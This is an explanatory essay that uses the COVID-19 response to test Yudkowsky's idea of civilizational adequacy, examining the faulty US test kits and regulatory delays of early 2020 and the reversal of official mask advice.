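# The COVID-19 response as a test of how well societies handle catastrophic risk

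## Civilizational adequacy and how a pandemic can test it

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the first known cases in December 2019, and within about three months the virus was spreading on every inhabited continent. In the first half of 2020 it infected 10 million people and killed about half a million, according to *How the Pandemic Defeated America* (2020), an article in The Atlantic. Governments have since reported more than seven million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the true toll is higher.

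A pandemic of this kind surprised few people who study epidemics. The science journalist Ed Yong had argued in 2018 that the United States was not ready for the pandemic that would eventually come. Bill Gates had given similar warnings for years, and in October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise about a new coronavirus spreading worldwide. Rich countries had warnings, money and good laboratories, which is why so many writers treat the pandemic as a test of civilizational adequacy, the degree to which a society's institutions take the good, affordable actions that people know to be available. Some AI researchers have since treated the result as evidence of how governments would handle dangerous AI.

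### From the genome to the vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. Any competent laboratory could then begin designing a test or a vaccine, so that date is a fair starting point for judging how fast societies responded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health authorities in Wuhan report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese and Australian scientists publish the viral genome |
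| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March 2020 | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives the vaccine of the American company Moderna |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech start their large final trials |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| 8 December 2020 | Britain begins vaccinating the public |
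| 11 December 2020 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 19 April 2021 | All American adults become eligible for vaccination |
| End of 2021 | More than half of the world's population has had at least one dose |

The first injection came only 65 days after the genome was published. Testing whether the vaccines were safe and effective took most of the nine months between that injection and the American authorization.

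A vaccine normally passes through three phases of trials in people. In phase 1 a few dozen healthy volunteers receive it while researchers watch for harm and look for a sensible dose. Phase 2 enrols hundreds and measures the immune response more carefully. Neither phase is large enough to establish that the vaccine prevents disease. A phase 3 trial can do that: researchers assign thousands or tens of thousands of volunteers at random to the vaccine or a placebo, send them back to ordinary life, and count who falls ill. They then calculate

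efficacy = 1 − (risk of disease in the vaccine group ÷ risk of disease in the placebo group)

so that 10 cases among the vaccinated, against 100 in a placebo group of the same size, give an efficacy of 90%. The formula explains a good part of the timetable. Nobody can work it out until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and researchers do not control how fast that happens. (A human challenge trial removes the wait: doctors deliberately infect volunteers under medical care.)

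In the United States, a company normally needs full FDA approval before it can sell a vaccine, which requires extensive evidence on safety, efficacy and manufacturing. After the government declares a health emergency, the FDA can instead grant an emergency use authorization, which has a lower standard and also covers drugs and diagnostic tests. The agency must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA largely decides how much evidence is enough to show that a product "may be effective."

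### What adequacy means

The idea of adequacy comes from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on AI. He starts with financial markets. If traders could predict that a share's price would rise next month, they would buy the share today and push the price up at once, removing the predictable gain. Economists call a price efficient when no such gain remains.

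Prices can stay wrong even when some people know they are wrong. Suppose foolish buyers bid up the houses in a small town. Sceptics can see that prices will fall, but they cannot sell short (borrow a house, sell it, and buy it back later at a lower price), so they can only stay away. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable because nobody can profit from knowing that its prices are wrong.

Adequacy extends this idea to things other than money. Yudkowsky's example is a part of society that is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, meaning that somebody has already taken the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply. Adequacy is defined relative to a rate, so a health system may be adequate at one price per life and inadequate at another. Assessing a system therefore means asking how low the price must be before somebody takes the opportunity.

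His opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, applies this to the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had claimed that the bank was creating far too little money and costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how an outsider could know that. The question was reasonable, and it reflects what the chapter calls modesty, the belief that experts in charge probably have reasons the critic has missed. Yudkowsky replied by looking at incentives. Only the bank could change the money supply, its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and traders who saw the mistake could not correct it. Nothing in economics implies that such a committee must act wisely. Soon afterwards, new leadership at the bank began creating money on a huge scale, and output grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

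Some readers of the chapter were unconvinced, and one pointed out that Japanese output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far behind 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment had never passed 5.6%. Central banks also have good historical reasons to fear experiments. These objections don't show that the bank's policy was right, but they make it a poor example of an obvious mistake. A short period of growth after a change of policy is also weak evidence about what caused the growth. An argument from incentives can show that an institution might persist in a mistake, but it takes separate evidence to show that the institution is making one.

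### Why known failures persist

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of lasting failure into three categories, a division he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The first covers decision-makers who do not bear the consequences of their decisions. For example, a regulator who approves a harmful drug will face hearings, but one who delays a good drug for a month will not be held accountable for the patients who died waiting.

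The second is knowledge that cannot reach decision-makers. A minister with hundreds of advisers has trouble recognising the one whose warning is correct, just as a used-car buyer has trouble recognising an honest seller, because a dishonest seller would say the same things.

The third cause, which the book treats as the most important, is the inadequate equilibrium, a bad state that persists because no one with the power to change it gains by doing so alone. Game theorists call a state that is stable in this way a Nash equilibrium. For example, scientists send their best papers to prestigious journals because universities favor candidates who publish there, and universities favor those candidates because the journals have the best papers. A publisher that owns such a journal can raise the price every year without losing either group.

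The causes do the most damage in combination. The book's long example is intravenous feeding for infants with bowel disease. American hospitals used soybean oil as the only fat, and in a trial that Yudkowsky cites, 18 of 49 infants on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the better mixture, because it was illegal to sell across state lines. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously, since researchers get little credit for the kind of large confirming study that might have settled the matter, and the few people who understood the problem had to compete for attention with everyone else promoting a cause.

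Yudkowsky also has a small model in which one well-placed person can often repair a system from outside if one part is broken, but usually not if two are. Suppose the academics in a research field chase citations, while the funders want to save lives. A cheap life-saving project that earns no citations will go undone only until an academic who doesn't care about citations comes along. If the funders are chasing prestige as well, that academic won't find money, and a lone generous funder won't find an academic to do the work.

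### When a failure counts

The book itself warns against the rule "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy". A pandemic failure counts against adequacy if a better action was known at the time, was feasible, and had benefits that clearly outweighed its drawbacks.

"Known" means that people with relevant evidence had argued for the action before the decision. One correct prediction is not enough, because among thousands of commentators somebody will always have guessed right. "Feasible" means possible with the staff, factories and laws of the time, or with changes that someone could have made quickly. If a statute prevented an action, the legislature that could have amended it may be at fault even if the agency that had to obey it is not. The third condition requires a clear margin because reasonable people disagree about close calls, as Yudkowsky's readers did about the Bank of Japan.

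This standard is ex ante, meaning that decisions are judged by what was known when they were made, regardless of how things turned out. Judging them by their outcomes would confuse luck with competence. The earliest data suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people would need hospital care, whereas researchers at Imperial College London later estimated 4.4%. A government that built emergency wards based on the early figures would have decided well even if the wards stayed empty. So would a government that bought millions of vaccine doses before the trials finished and then had to throw them away, provided the chance of success had justified the price.

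Hindsight also distorts the critics' record. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 post about what the pandemic implies for existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival), collects forecasts from people who expected governments to fail. One, made on 1 March, was for 190 to 760 million deaths. A few months later, professional forecasters put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. The pessimists' estimates of how the virus spread were roughly correct, but, according to the post, they underestimated how forcefully people would react once the danger was close.

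British officials made a similar mistake. Behavioural scientists who advised the government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, which was one reason the government delayed ordering one. Compliance then exceeded their expectations. Under an ex ante standard, that later compliance doesn't show whether the advisers were inadequate or just wrong. Italy's lockdown matters much more, because it covered the whole country from 9 March, two weeks before Britain's, and the advisers could have checked their assumption against a European democracy while they still held it.

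The same post's explanation is that governments planned badly, but both they and their citizens were strongly and reliably averse to immediate danger. An outbreak grows when R, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In places with little coordinated policy, R kept returning to about 1. The post suggests that this happened because people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. In many countries people did start going out less before any government ordered them to, which supports the idea, though the post is based on only the first few months of the pandemic. Deliberate policy reduced R further, to between 0.6 and 0.8 in European lockdowns and to 0.4 in Wuhan. A society can evidently plan poorly and still react fairly well to immediate danger, and a single grade for its response would hide that difference.

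### Whose adequacy?

In late June 2020 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the American figures weekly, declared that the United States had failed to contain the virus. Confirmed cases in the South had risen from about 76,000 to 107,000 in a week. Outside New York, the share of positive tests had risen from 5.5% to 8.4% in two weeks. His explanation was that "our civilization is profoundly inadequate" and has lost its ability to do things.

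Some of his readers objected to the word "civilization". One wrote that Europe had suffered more at first but had since done well, so the charge could apply only to the United States. Another argued that every country belongs to human civilization, so if some handled the virus much better, civilization cannot explain the American failure. A defender answered that the claim was about one particular civilization falling short of what a well-functioning one would do. The critic replied that this narrows Yudkowsky's thesis, which used Japan as its example and was about humanity's general competence, and that anyone who wants to predict how the world will handle another danger needs the broad version.

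A government fails when its officials pass up an action that was open to them. A country's institutions fail when its agencies, courts and legislature between them leave no official free to act. Only an opportunity that nearly every country missed is evidence that civilization as a whole is inadequate. When one country does what another called impossible, its success is the best available proof that the action was feasible. That strengthens the case against the second country and weakens the case against civilization. The case against civilization can still hold in a weaker form if the successes depended on something most countries lack, such as recent experience of SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus that struck parts of Asia in 2003.

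Another reader doubted that large societies had "lost" the ability to act together at scale, arguing that they had never had it except by accident or for short periods, mostly wars and the space race. Someone else replied that the ability had existed and was now lost, but that the United States could never have eradicated the virus. If so, failing to eradicate it does not count as inadequacy, because adequacy requires only what is feasible, though smaller failures would still count. A British reader thought that most Western European governments could react to an unmistakable warning that disaster would strike within a month, but to little else. The reader's example was contact tracing, which was slow and might easily have worked with perhaps twenty times the budget. That guess may be wrong, but it is worth debating because the cost of twenty times as many tracers can be compared with the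 cost of another lockdown.

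## The delay of coronavirus testing in the United States, January to March 2020

Governments need laboratory tests to identify people with COVID-19 so they can trace and isolate them, because the early symptoms look like those of flu. The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first cases on 20 January 2020, but by mid-March South Korea had tested about thirty times as many people per capita. Until early March, nearly every American sample went to one laboratory complex in Atlanta run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

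### The faulty kit

When a new disease appears, the CDC usually makes the first American test and sends it to state and local public health laboratories. Its coronavirus test used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Short strands of DNA called primers attach to chosen stretches of the virus's genetic material, a machine copies those stretches repeatedly, and a labelled strand called a probe gives off light as the copies build up. The kit had three sets of primers and probes. N1 and N2 matched the new virus, and N3 matched all SARS-like coronaviruses, in case the new one mutated. Before testing patients, each laboratory had to run the kit on virus-free samples and confirm that the probes gave off no light.

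The FDA authorized the kit on 4 February, a day after the CDC completed its application, and the CDC began shipping it on 5 February. Ten laboratories had reported problems with N3 by 10 February, and 26 had by 12 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees both agencies. Some laboratories also had trouble with N1.

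CDC scientists identified the causes much later. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that synthetic viral DNA had contaminated N1 while the bulk material was in a research laboratory for quality checks. N3 had a design flaw in which its probe and one of its primers stuck to each other and produced a false light signal when no virus was present. This happened in 97% of the virus-free samples the team tested with the distributed kits, compared with 0.5 to 2% in the batch the CDC had used to validate the design. Older reagents gave more false signals, so laboratories using the kits in February may have seen a lower rate. The flaw was easy to miss in the validation batch. At a rate of 1%, a check of twenty virus-free samples would show no false signal about four times in five.

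The contamination was easier to prevent. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes a research laboratory that had two or three scientists, a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year and no procedures for manufacturing a kit. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 extra staff on 15 January and got about 13, some of them part-time. Because space was short, another CDC laboratory made synthetic viral material and kit ingredients at the same time, which it normally avoided for fear of contamination. Staff used four different versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before the checks were complete. An early official summary blamed the small laboratory, but BuzzFeed News, which obtained internal documents, questioned this because Congress, CDC leaders and several administrations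 had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

A faulty first batch is an ordinary accident when tests are made in a hurry, but fixing this one took longer than necessary. Laboratories could have ignored N3, and CDC scientists report in *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* that N1 and N2 alone gave the same positive and negative results in 2,437 specimens. The FDA did not allow laboratories to skip N3 until 26 February, 16 days after the first complaints. It also suggested that the CDC bring in two outside manufacturers, who then produced millions of tests within weeks. The CDC could have arranged that in January, before anyone knew of a fault.

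### Why other laboratories could not step in

Hospitals and universities often make their own tests, known as laboratory-developed tests, and in normal times the FDA mostly does not review them. On 4 February, the HHS secretary issued a declaration that made emergency use authorizations possible but also made it unlawful for these laboratories to test patients without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Development and Regulation of Domestic Diagnostic Testing for Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) explains that emergency authorization is faster for a company selling kits because it replaces a much longer review. For a hospital laboratory that would otherwise have faced no FDA review, it is an extra requirement.

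The FDA did not have to enforce the requirement. Sharfstein, Becker and Mello (2020), in *Diagnostic Testing for the Novel Coronavirus*, wrote that the agency had broad discretion over which tests to allow and relied on the CDC's test alone so that early case counts would be accurate. Laboratories across the country already ran PCR tests and could have followed the German protocol that the WHO had adopted. Becker had a stake in the dispute because he ran the association of public health laboratories that was fighting the rule, but Sharfstein had been the FDA's second-in-command. The three also pointed out that professional societies had warned in 2016 about access to testing in an emergency.

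Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, applied to the FDA to authorize his coronavirus test. According to an account reposted in *The Infuriating Story of How the Government Stalled* (Tullman, 2020), he emailed his application and then learned that he also had to mail a printed copy with the files on a disc or memory stick, which he did on 20 February. Four days later the FDA asked him to check that his test did not react to older viruses. The FDA has replied to such complaints that it authorized the CDC's test and one from New York State within 24 hours of a complete submission, which is true but excludes the time it took to complete the submission.

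Senior officials did not know how few laboratories were testing. The FDA assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were, then learned from press reports that few were. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, CDC officials said that seven were testing, and that these seven and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. The HHS Office of Inspector General later learned that many other laboratories did not know they could apply for an authorization.

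On 24 February the public health laboratories asked the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to let them use their own tests. He answered two days later that false results could do serious harm and that they were welcome to apply for authorization. On 29 February the FDA relented and allowed qualified laboratories to begin testing once they had validated a test and notified the agency, provided they applied for authorization within 15 working days. Greninger's laboratory was fully running within two days, according to KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Seattle Scientists Ramped Up Tests As Coronavirus Closed In*, and was soon testing hundreds of samples a day. Nationally, 65 laboratories had joined by late March and 245 by 11 May.

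Congress passed no law to make this possible. The FDA could have issued the same policy on 10 February, when it learned that its only authorized test was failing.

### Who could have a test, and the Seattle Flu Study

At first the CDC accepted for testing only people with a fever and respiratory symptoms who had travelled from Wuhan. Rationing made sense while so few tests were available, but testing only travellers could not reveal that the virus was spreading among people who had not travelled. Even the first known American patient, a man in the Seattle area who had visited Wuhan, did not meet the criteria, and the CDC tested him because worried state officials pressed for it. The agency dropped its specific criteria on 4 March. Sharfstein and colleagues thought the criteria too narrow, but also worried that a sudden rush of mildly ill people would overwhelm clinics and infect patients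 in waiting rooms.

The Seattle Flu Study offered a way around the criteria. For months, Helen Chu, an infectious disease expert, and her colleagues had been collecting nasal swabs from residents with symptoms, and their laboratories could have tested the same swabs for the coronavirus. The Las Vegas Sun's *It's just everywhere already*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how she and the state's epidemiologist, Scott Lindquist, spent weeks asking for permission. CDC officials referred them to the FDA. The FDA said it could not approve the test because the laboratory was certified only for research, and clinical certification could take months. Officials also objected that the participants had not explicitly agreed to this use of their samples.

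On 25 February the team started testing anyway. Two days later a technician found the virus in a swab from a local teenager who had not travelled and had no link to any known case. The researchers told local health officials. The next morning the state laboratory, which had just become able to test, confirmed the result. The boy had just walked into school when officials reached him, and they sent him home. That same day, Lindquist recalled, federal officials told Chu to "cease and desist".

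Officials partly relented a day later, allowing the study to test new samples but not the thousands in its freezers. On 2 March the university's ethics board decided that it would be unethical not to test and report. Researchers then found infections in stored swabs from as early as 20 February, a week before anyone knew that the virus was spreading locally. On 9 March state regulators again ordered the researchers to stop testing until the laboratory had clinical certification.

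The rules had reasonable purposes. People who give a swab for flu research have a right to know what scientists will do with it, and patients may act on a wrong result from an uncertified laboratory. But a certified laboratory could check a positive result within a day, as the state did with the teenager's, and researchers could have asked participants for new consent. The study also found people whom doctors would have missed, since only seven of the 25 participants infected between 1 January and 9 March had sought medical care.

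Chu's team initially thought that the virus might have circulated undetected for six weeks, because its genome resembled that of the virus from the January patient. Later genetic studies cast doubt on a direct link, and the outbreak may have started in February, so testing in January might have found nothing. The stored samples are stronger evidence that officials could have learned of the outbreak a week sooner.

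### South Korea and the cost of two weeks

South Korea did not have enough tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and afterwards changed its law to allow emergency authorization of tests. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, health officials called in representatives of more than 20 companies, asked them for a test and promised quick approval.

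| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First company's test authorized | 4 February | 12 March |
| Tests by about 17 March | 290,000 | 60,000 |
| Tests per 1,000 people | 5.6 | 0.2 |

South Korea authorized its first commercial test on the same day that the FDA authorized the CDC's kit, and authorized a second company's test about a week later. Korean companies needed permission too, so strict authorization rules alone cannot explain the gap in testing. Korean officials recruited several suppliers at once, while American officials waited for one and had no backup plan.

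The delay was costly because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every *d* days, then after *t* days

infections = starting number × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

If infections double every 3.5 days, 100 infections would become 1,600 after two weeks without testing. At the same rate, infections would rise 43-fold over the 19 days between the first complaints about the test kit and the FDA's change of policy. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If infections doubled every five days, they would rise sevenfold in two weeks rather than sixteenfold.

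These figures measure how much the epidemic grew while officials could not see it. Testing alone would not have prevented that growth, since a test prevents an infection only if someone acts on the result. But even a fairly modest slowdown would have had a large benefit. If testing and isolation had lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 days to seven, the 100 infections would have become 400 in two weeks instead of 1,600.

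### Would bad tests have been worse than none?

FDA officials defended their caution in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* with the example of a test that correctly identifies 98% of infected people and 99% of uninfected people. If the country tested five million people a day and 1% of them were infected, the test would miss 1,000 cases and give 49,500 uninfected people a positive result each day. About half of all positive results would be false.

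The arithmetic is right, but it applies to mass screening of healthy people, which nobody could have attempted in February 2020. Doctors wanted to test patients with unexplained pneumonia and contacts of known cases. If 10% of such a group is infected, the same test gives 98 true positives and nine false positives for every 1,000 people tested. Doctors could isolate all 107 and test them again.

The FDA had better evidence from what happened after it relaxed the rules. It found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications it examined from laboratories. In most cases it helped the laboratory fix the problem and testing continued, but some patients may have received wrong results in the meantime. Antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, had worse problems. From 16 March the FDA let companies sell them without any authorization, and by the end of April 164 were on the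 market, some with false claims that they could diagnose current infection. FDA officials have since called that policy flawed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) argues for permanent FDA oversight of laboratory tests partly on these grounds.

This is a good argument for requiring some review, but a weaker one for allowing only one test. The CDC's kit had passed FDA review, and laboratory staff discovered its fault when they ran their own checks before using it on patients. The policy of 29 February kept those checks and still required an application afterwards. FDA officials now say they would prefer a handful of well-validated designs, with manufacturers lined up in advance, to the scores of tests they ended up reviewing. A handful of designs would also have protected the country if any one of them had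 failed.

A more practical defence is that many laboratories could not have started much earlier, even under looser rules. They needed virus samples to validate their tests, and most had little access to them until the middle or end of March. Of the test developers who tried to obtain samples and answered the Inspector General's survey, 77% reported difficulty. A freer policy on 10 February would therefore have helped well-equipped laboratories such as Greninger's, but it would not have produced mass testing that month.

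Tests alone would not have contained the virus. Contractors had released more than five million CDC tests by the second week of March, but by 17 March American laboratories had run only about 60,000 tests of any kind, and swabs and chemicals were running short. Britain had a working test in January, but stopped testing most people with mild symptoms on 12 March, when cases exceeded its testing capacity. South Korea combined its tests with aggressive tracing and isolation, and its experience with MERS made both easier. Even with plenty of tests in February, the American government might well have failed at tracing and isolation.

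Even so, early testing would have shown Americans that the danger was close, and they began staying at home once they saw this. In Seattle, a school closed after one positive result, and the news alerted the whole region. Earlier testing would probably have prompted the same reaction sooner in several cities. That would have fallen well short of containment, but it would have helped a great deal when infections were doubling twice a week.

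### Cheap tests at home

A similar dispute arose over rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins and give results in minutes without a laboratory. They miss more infections than PCR tests do, but many of the missed infections are in people who carry little virus and are less likely to pass it on. Some epidemiologists therefore argued in 2020 that frequent, cheap tests would prevent more transmission than a few accurate tests with slow results.

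The FDA judged the tests mainly as a way to diagnose individual patients. It published no template for antigen-test applications until 11 May 2020, and some developers complained to the Inspector General that reviewers kept changing their requirements. *FDA authorizes home sample kit for Everlywell* (McCarty, 2020) reported that the agency halted a Seattle programme that same month in which people swabbed themselves at home, although it authorized a company's home-sampling kit at about the same time. For months every authorized test required a prescription, so that a clinician could interpret the result. Money was less of an obstacle, since by early October the federal government had awarded about $476 million to 22 companies developing laboratory and rapid tests, according to the National Academies.

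In December 2020 the FDA authorized the first complete home test that Americans could buy without a prescription, which cost about $30. In April 2021 American pharmacies began selling a pack of two for about $24. Germany approved its first self-tests in late February 2021, and within two weeks supermarkets were selling them for about €5 each. By summer they cost around €1. In England everyone could get two free tests a week from April 2021. The English price is little evidence about the effects of regulation, because taxpayers paid for the tests. The German price is a better comparison, because Germans bought tests in ordinary shops from many competing suppliers. The FDA had authorized few suppliers, which probably kept the American price high.

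The FDA's choice here was less clearly wrong than its choice in February 2020. In June 2021 it told Americans to throw away the Innova test, which Britain was distributing by the million, because the maker had not shown that it worked well enough. In a mass-testing trial in Liverpool, the test had missed more than half of the infections that PCR found, but it caught most of those with a lot of virus. Germany and Britain also had large waves of infection after home tests became cheap. Regulators had good reason to be unsure how people would use the tests, and the case for the cheaper approach rests more on plausible reasoning than on measured results.

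### Error, rules and incentives

The contamination and the badly designed N3 set were technical errors that by themselves should have delayed testing by a few days. The delay lasted weeks because the emergency rule kept other laboratories from helping. The rule would have done less harm at the start if the CDC's kit had worked. This matches Yudkowsky's point that people can often work around one broken part of a system but rarely around two. The rule was easier to fix than the kit, since FDA officials could change it with an announcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later recommended that the FDA set out in advance when it would waive authorization, MedTech Dive reported.

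The role of incentives in the delay is harder to prove. Yudkowsky argues that regulators are held responsible for harmful approvals but not for delays. Hahn's letter of 26 February fits that account, since it dwelt on the harm of false results when most of the country had no results. But the FDA reversed itself three days later. Its officials had also wrongly believed until 21 February that dozens of laboratories were testing, so ignorance explains the first part of the delay at least as well as self-protection does.

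There is better evidence about incentives in other parts of the testing effort. CDC employees told auditors that when the test team begged for help, other units held back staff to "keep their own teams together". The agency had put off a common quality system for its laboratories mainly because of the cost. After 16 March, companies could sell diagnostic tests before authorization, but few did. One company that tried found that insurers would not pay for its test. Authorization also brought protection from some lawsuits.

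The most basic failure was that for eleven days after the first complaints, the FDA did not know how many laboratories could test for the virus. Fixing this would have required no change in anyone's incentives. Only about a hundred public health laboratories had the kit, and a few people could have found out by phone in a day.

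## The reversal of official advice on masks

In the weeks when few Americans could get a test, federal officials also told the public not to wear masks. The CDC reversed that advice on 3 April 2020, and the WHO changed its advice two months later. Critics say the advice was wrong. Many also make a more serious charge, that officials knew it was wrong and gave it anyway to save masks for hospitals. That charge rests on different evidence.

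The word "mask" covers several products. An N95 respirator seals against the face and filters out at least 95% of very small particles. A surgical mask, which the WHO calls a medical mask, fits loosely. Cloth masks vary by maker. Any of these might protect the wearer, or protect other people from an infected wearer, which doctors call source control.

### From "stop buying masks" to cloth coverings

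The CDC (2020) told reporters on 31 January that it did not recommend masks for the general public and that the virus "is not spreading in your communities". In its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, reviewed on 8 February, the agency advised masks only for people with symptoms and those caring for the sick.

Official advice against masks became more forceful at the end of February. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, posted a tweet, reproduced by 10News, that began "Seriously people- STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", but that everyone would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On 8 March he said on television that masks "do not work for the general public". In *March 2020* (2020), an interview CBS published the same day, Anthony Fauci, who led the federal institute for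 infectious diseases, gave similar advice: "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask."

Less than four weeks later the CDC issued its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings*, which advised people to cover their faces in shops and other places where they could not keep their distance from others. It still reserved surgical masks and N95s for health workers.

The WHO did not follow at once. In its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), dated 6 April, it wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that masks protected healthy people in the wider community. It found no basis for recommending cloth masks or for advising against them. On 5 June the WHO issued a new edition. Where the virus was spreading, it advised governments to encourage cloth masks in places such as shops, buses and crowded workplaces, and medical masks for people who could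 not keep their distance and were over 60 or already ill.

### Three reasons for the early advice

In January 2024, Fauci explained the early advice against public mask-wearing to congressional investigators, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024). He said that health workers were short of masks, that there was no good evidence masks worked outside hospitals, and that officials did not realize how many infections came from people without symptoms.

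The evidence on masks really was uncertain. In trials in American university residences before the pandemic, students given masks had somewhat fewer flu-like illnesses, but no fewer laboratory-confirmed cases of flu. A cautious scientist could conclude that nobody knew whether masks helped in everyday life. Surgeon General Jerome Adams went further and told the public that they did not help.

Ignorance of silent spread, meaning spread from people without symptoms, is a weaker excuse, especially for the later weeks. Adams used it in July 2020, in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation" on July 12, 2020* (2020), saying that earlier coronaviruses had rarely spread this way. But at the January briefing where the CDC advised against masks, its officials had also mentioned a new report of silent spread from Germany. That report was shaky, because the woman supposedly without symptoms had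 in fact felt mildly ill, but better ones soon followed. When the CDC changed its advice in April, it listed seven "recent studies", all about silent spread and none about masks. Four of them, including the German report, had appeared by 21 February, a week before Adams's tweet. The excuse is weaker still for the WHO, which accepted on 6 April that people could probably pass on the virus before they felt ill, and still did not recommend masks.

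The shortage of surgical masks and N95s was real, and it justified asking the public not to buy them, but it did not justify discouraging face coverings made from scarves or old T-shirts, which hospitals were not seeking. The CDC's April advice solved the supply problem by recommending cloth coverings and asking the public to leave surgical masks and N95s for health workers. That advice did not depend on any discovery made in March.

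Judged by what was known at the time, the advice was probably a mistake by early March. Widespread masking was a known alternative. People in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea were already doing it, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times on 17 March that Americans should hear the truth about both the benefits of masks and the shortage. It was also feasible, since the Czech government required face coverings from the middle of that month and citizens sewed their own. The downsides were small. The WHO worried that people in masks would touch their faces more and feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance. These concerns were reasonable to raise but largely guesswork. Whether the benefit was large enough to make this an important mistake depends on the results of the trials.

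### Did officials mislead the public?

The best evidence that supply concerns shaped the early advice against masks comes from the officials themselves. In June 2020 Fauci explained that masks had been "in very short supply" when the advice was given and that health workers needed them, and he said in the same interview that "masks work", as The Hill's *Fauci* reported. NewsNation quoted Adams as writing in 2021 that the two of them had "prematurely, & wrongly advised against masks". He added that the purpose had been to "save the medical masks" for medical workers, and those were the only masks available, according to WISH-TV's *Dr. Jerome Adams*. But a year earlier, on CBS News, he had called supply only "a part of it" and said that the primary reason was the science.

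Two facts count against concluding from those remarks alone that officials thought masks worked and said otherwise. Officials were open about their concern over supply, which takes up half of Adams's original tweet. The CDC was also advising against masks in January, when it said that it did not routinely recommend them for colds and flu either, so the advice began as ordinary policy.

The third is an email Fauci sent on 5 February 2020 to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who had asked whether to take a mask on a trip. He wrote that the typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus", because the virus could pass through the material. One traveller's mask made no difference to the national supply, and Fauci had no evident reason to deceive her. When congressional staff pointed out that neither the virus nor the fabric had changed since then, he answered that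 he had been referring to poor fit, and that later studies showed some protection from masks, with cloth and surgical masks giving the least and N95s the most. His email had mentioned the material rather than the fit, but it is still good evidence that in February he doubted masks in private as well as in public.

Officials most likely thought masks did little for the public and knew that hospitals were running out, so they had no incentive to mention how uncertain they were. They could have accurately said, "We don't know whether these help you, and nurses need them." Calling masks "NOT effective" was a stronger claim than they could support, and they probably made it because of the shortage. If so, the claim was misleading but not a lie. Officials made matters worse when they later gave supply as the reason, which encouraged people to conclude that the scientific reason had been a pretext.

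After the reversal, officials remained overconfident and made stronger claims than the trials support. In July 2020 Adams said the country could turn its outbreak around in two or three weeks if enough people wore face coverings and kept their distance. Fauci told the House Oversight Committee that his three early beliefs "were all disproven", including the one about evidence outside hospitals.

### Droplets and aerosols

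How much a mask can help depends on how the virus travels, which scientists were debating at the same time. People release particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk and cough. On the traditional view, respiratory viruses travel mostly in droplets, which are heavy enough to land within a metre or two. Aerosols are particles small enough to float. In still air, a droplet 100 micrometres across falls from head height in about five seconds. A small particle's falling speed is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter, so a 5-micrometre particle falls about 400 times more slowly and takes around half an hour.

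If droplets cause most infections, people should stand apart, wash their hands and wipe surfaces. If aerosols are also an important source of infection, people should also open windows, avoid crowded rooms and wear masks that seal, since floating particles follow the air through any gap.

On 28 March 2020 the WHO declared on social media that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". In its June guidance, however, it accepted that the virus might become airborne during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, and called other aerosol spread "an area of active research". Some teams had found the virus's genetic material in hospital air and others had not, and finding it did not prove that the air was infectious.

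There was already evidence from outside hospitals. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Washington State, one of whom had symptoms, met for a two-and-a-half-hour practice. Investigators later counted 52 confirmed or probable infections among the others. Close contact and shared snacks may account for some of these, but droplets that fall within two metres do not easily explain so many.

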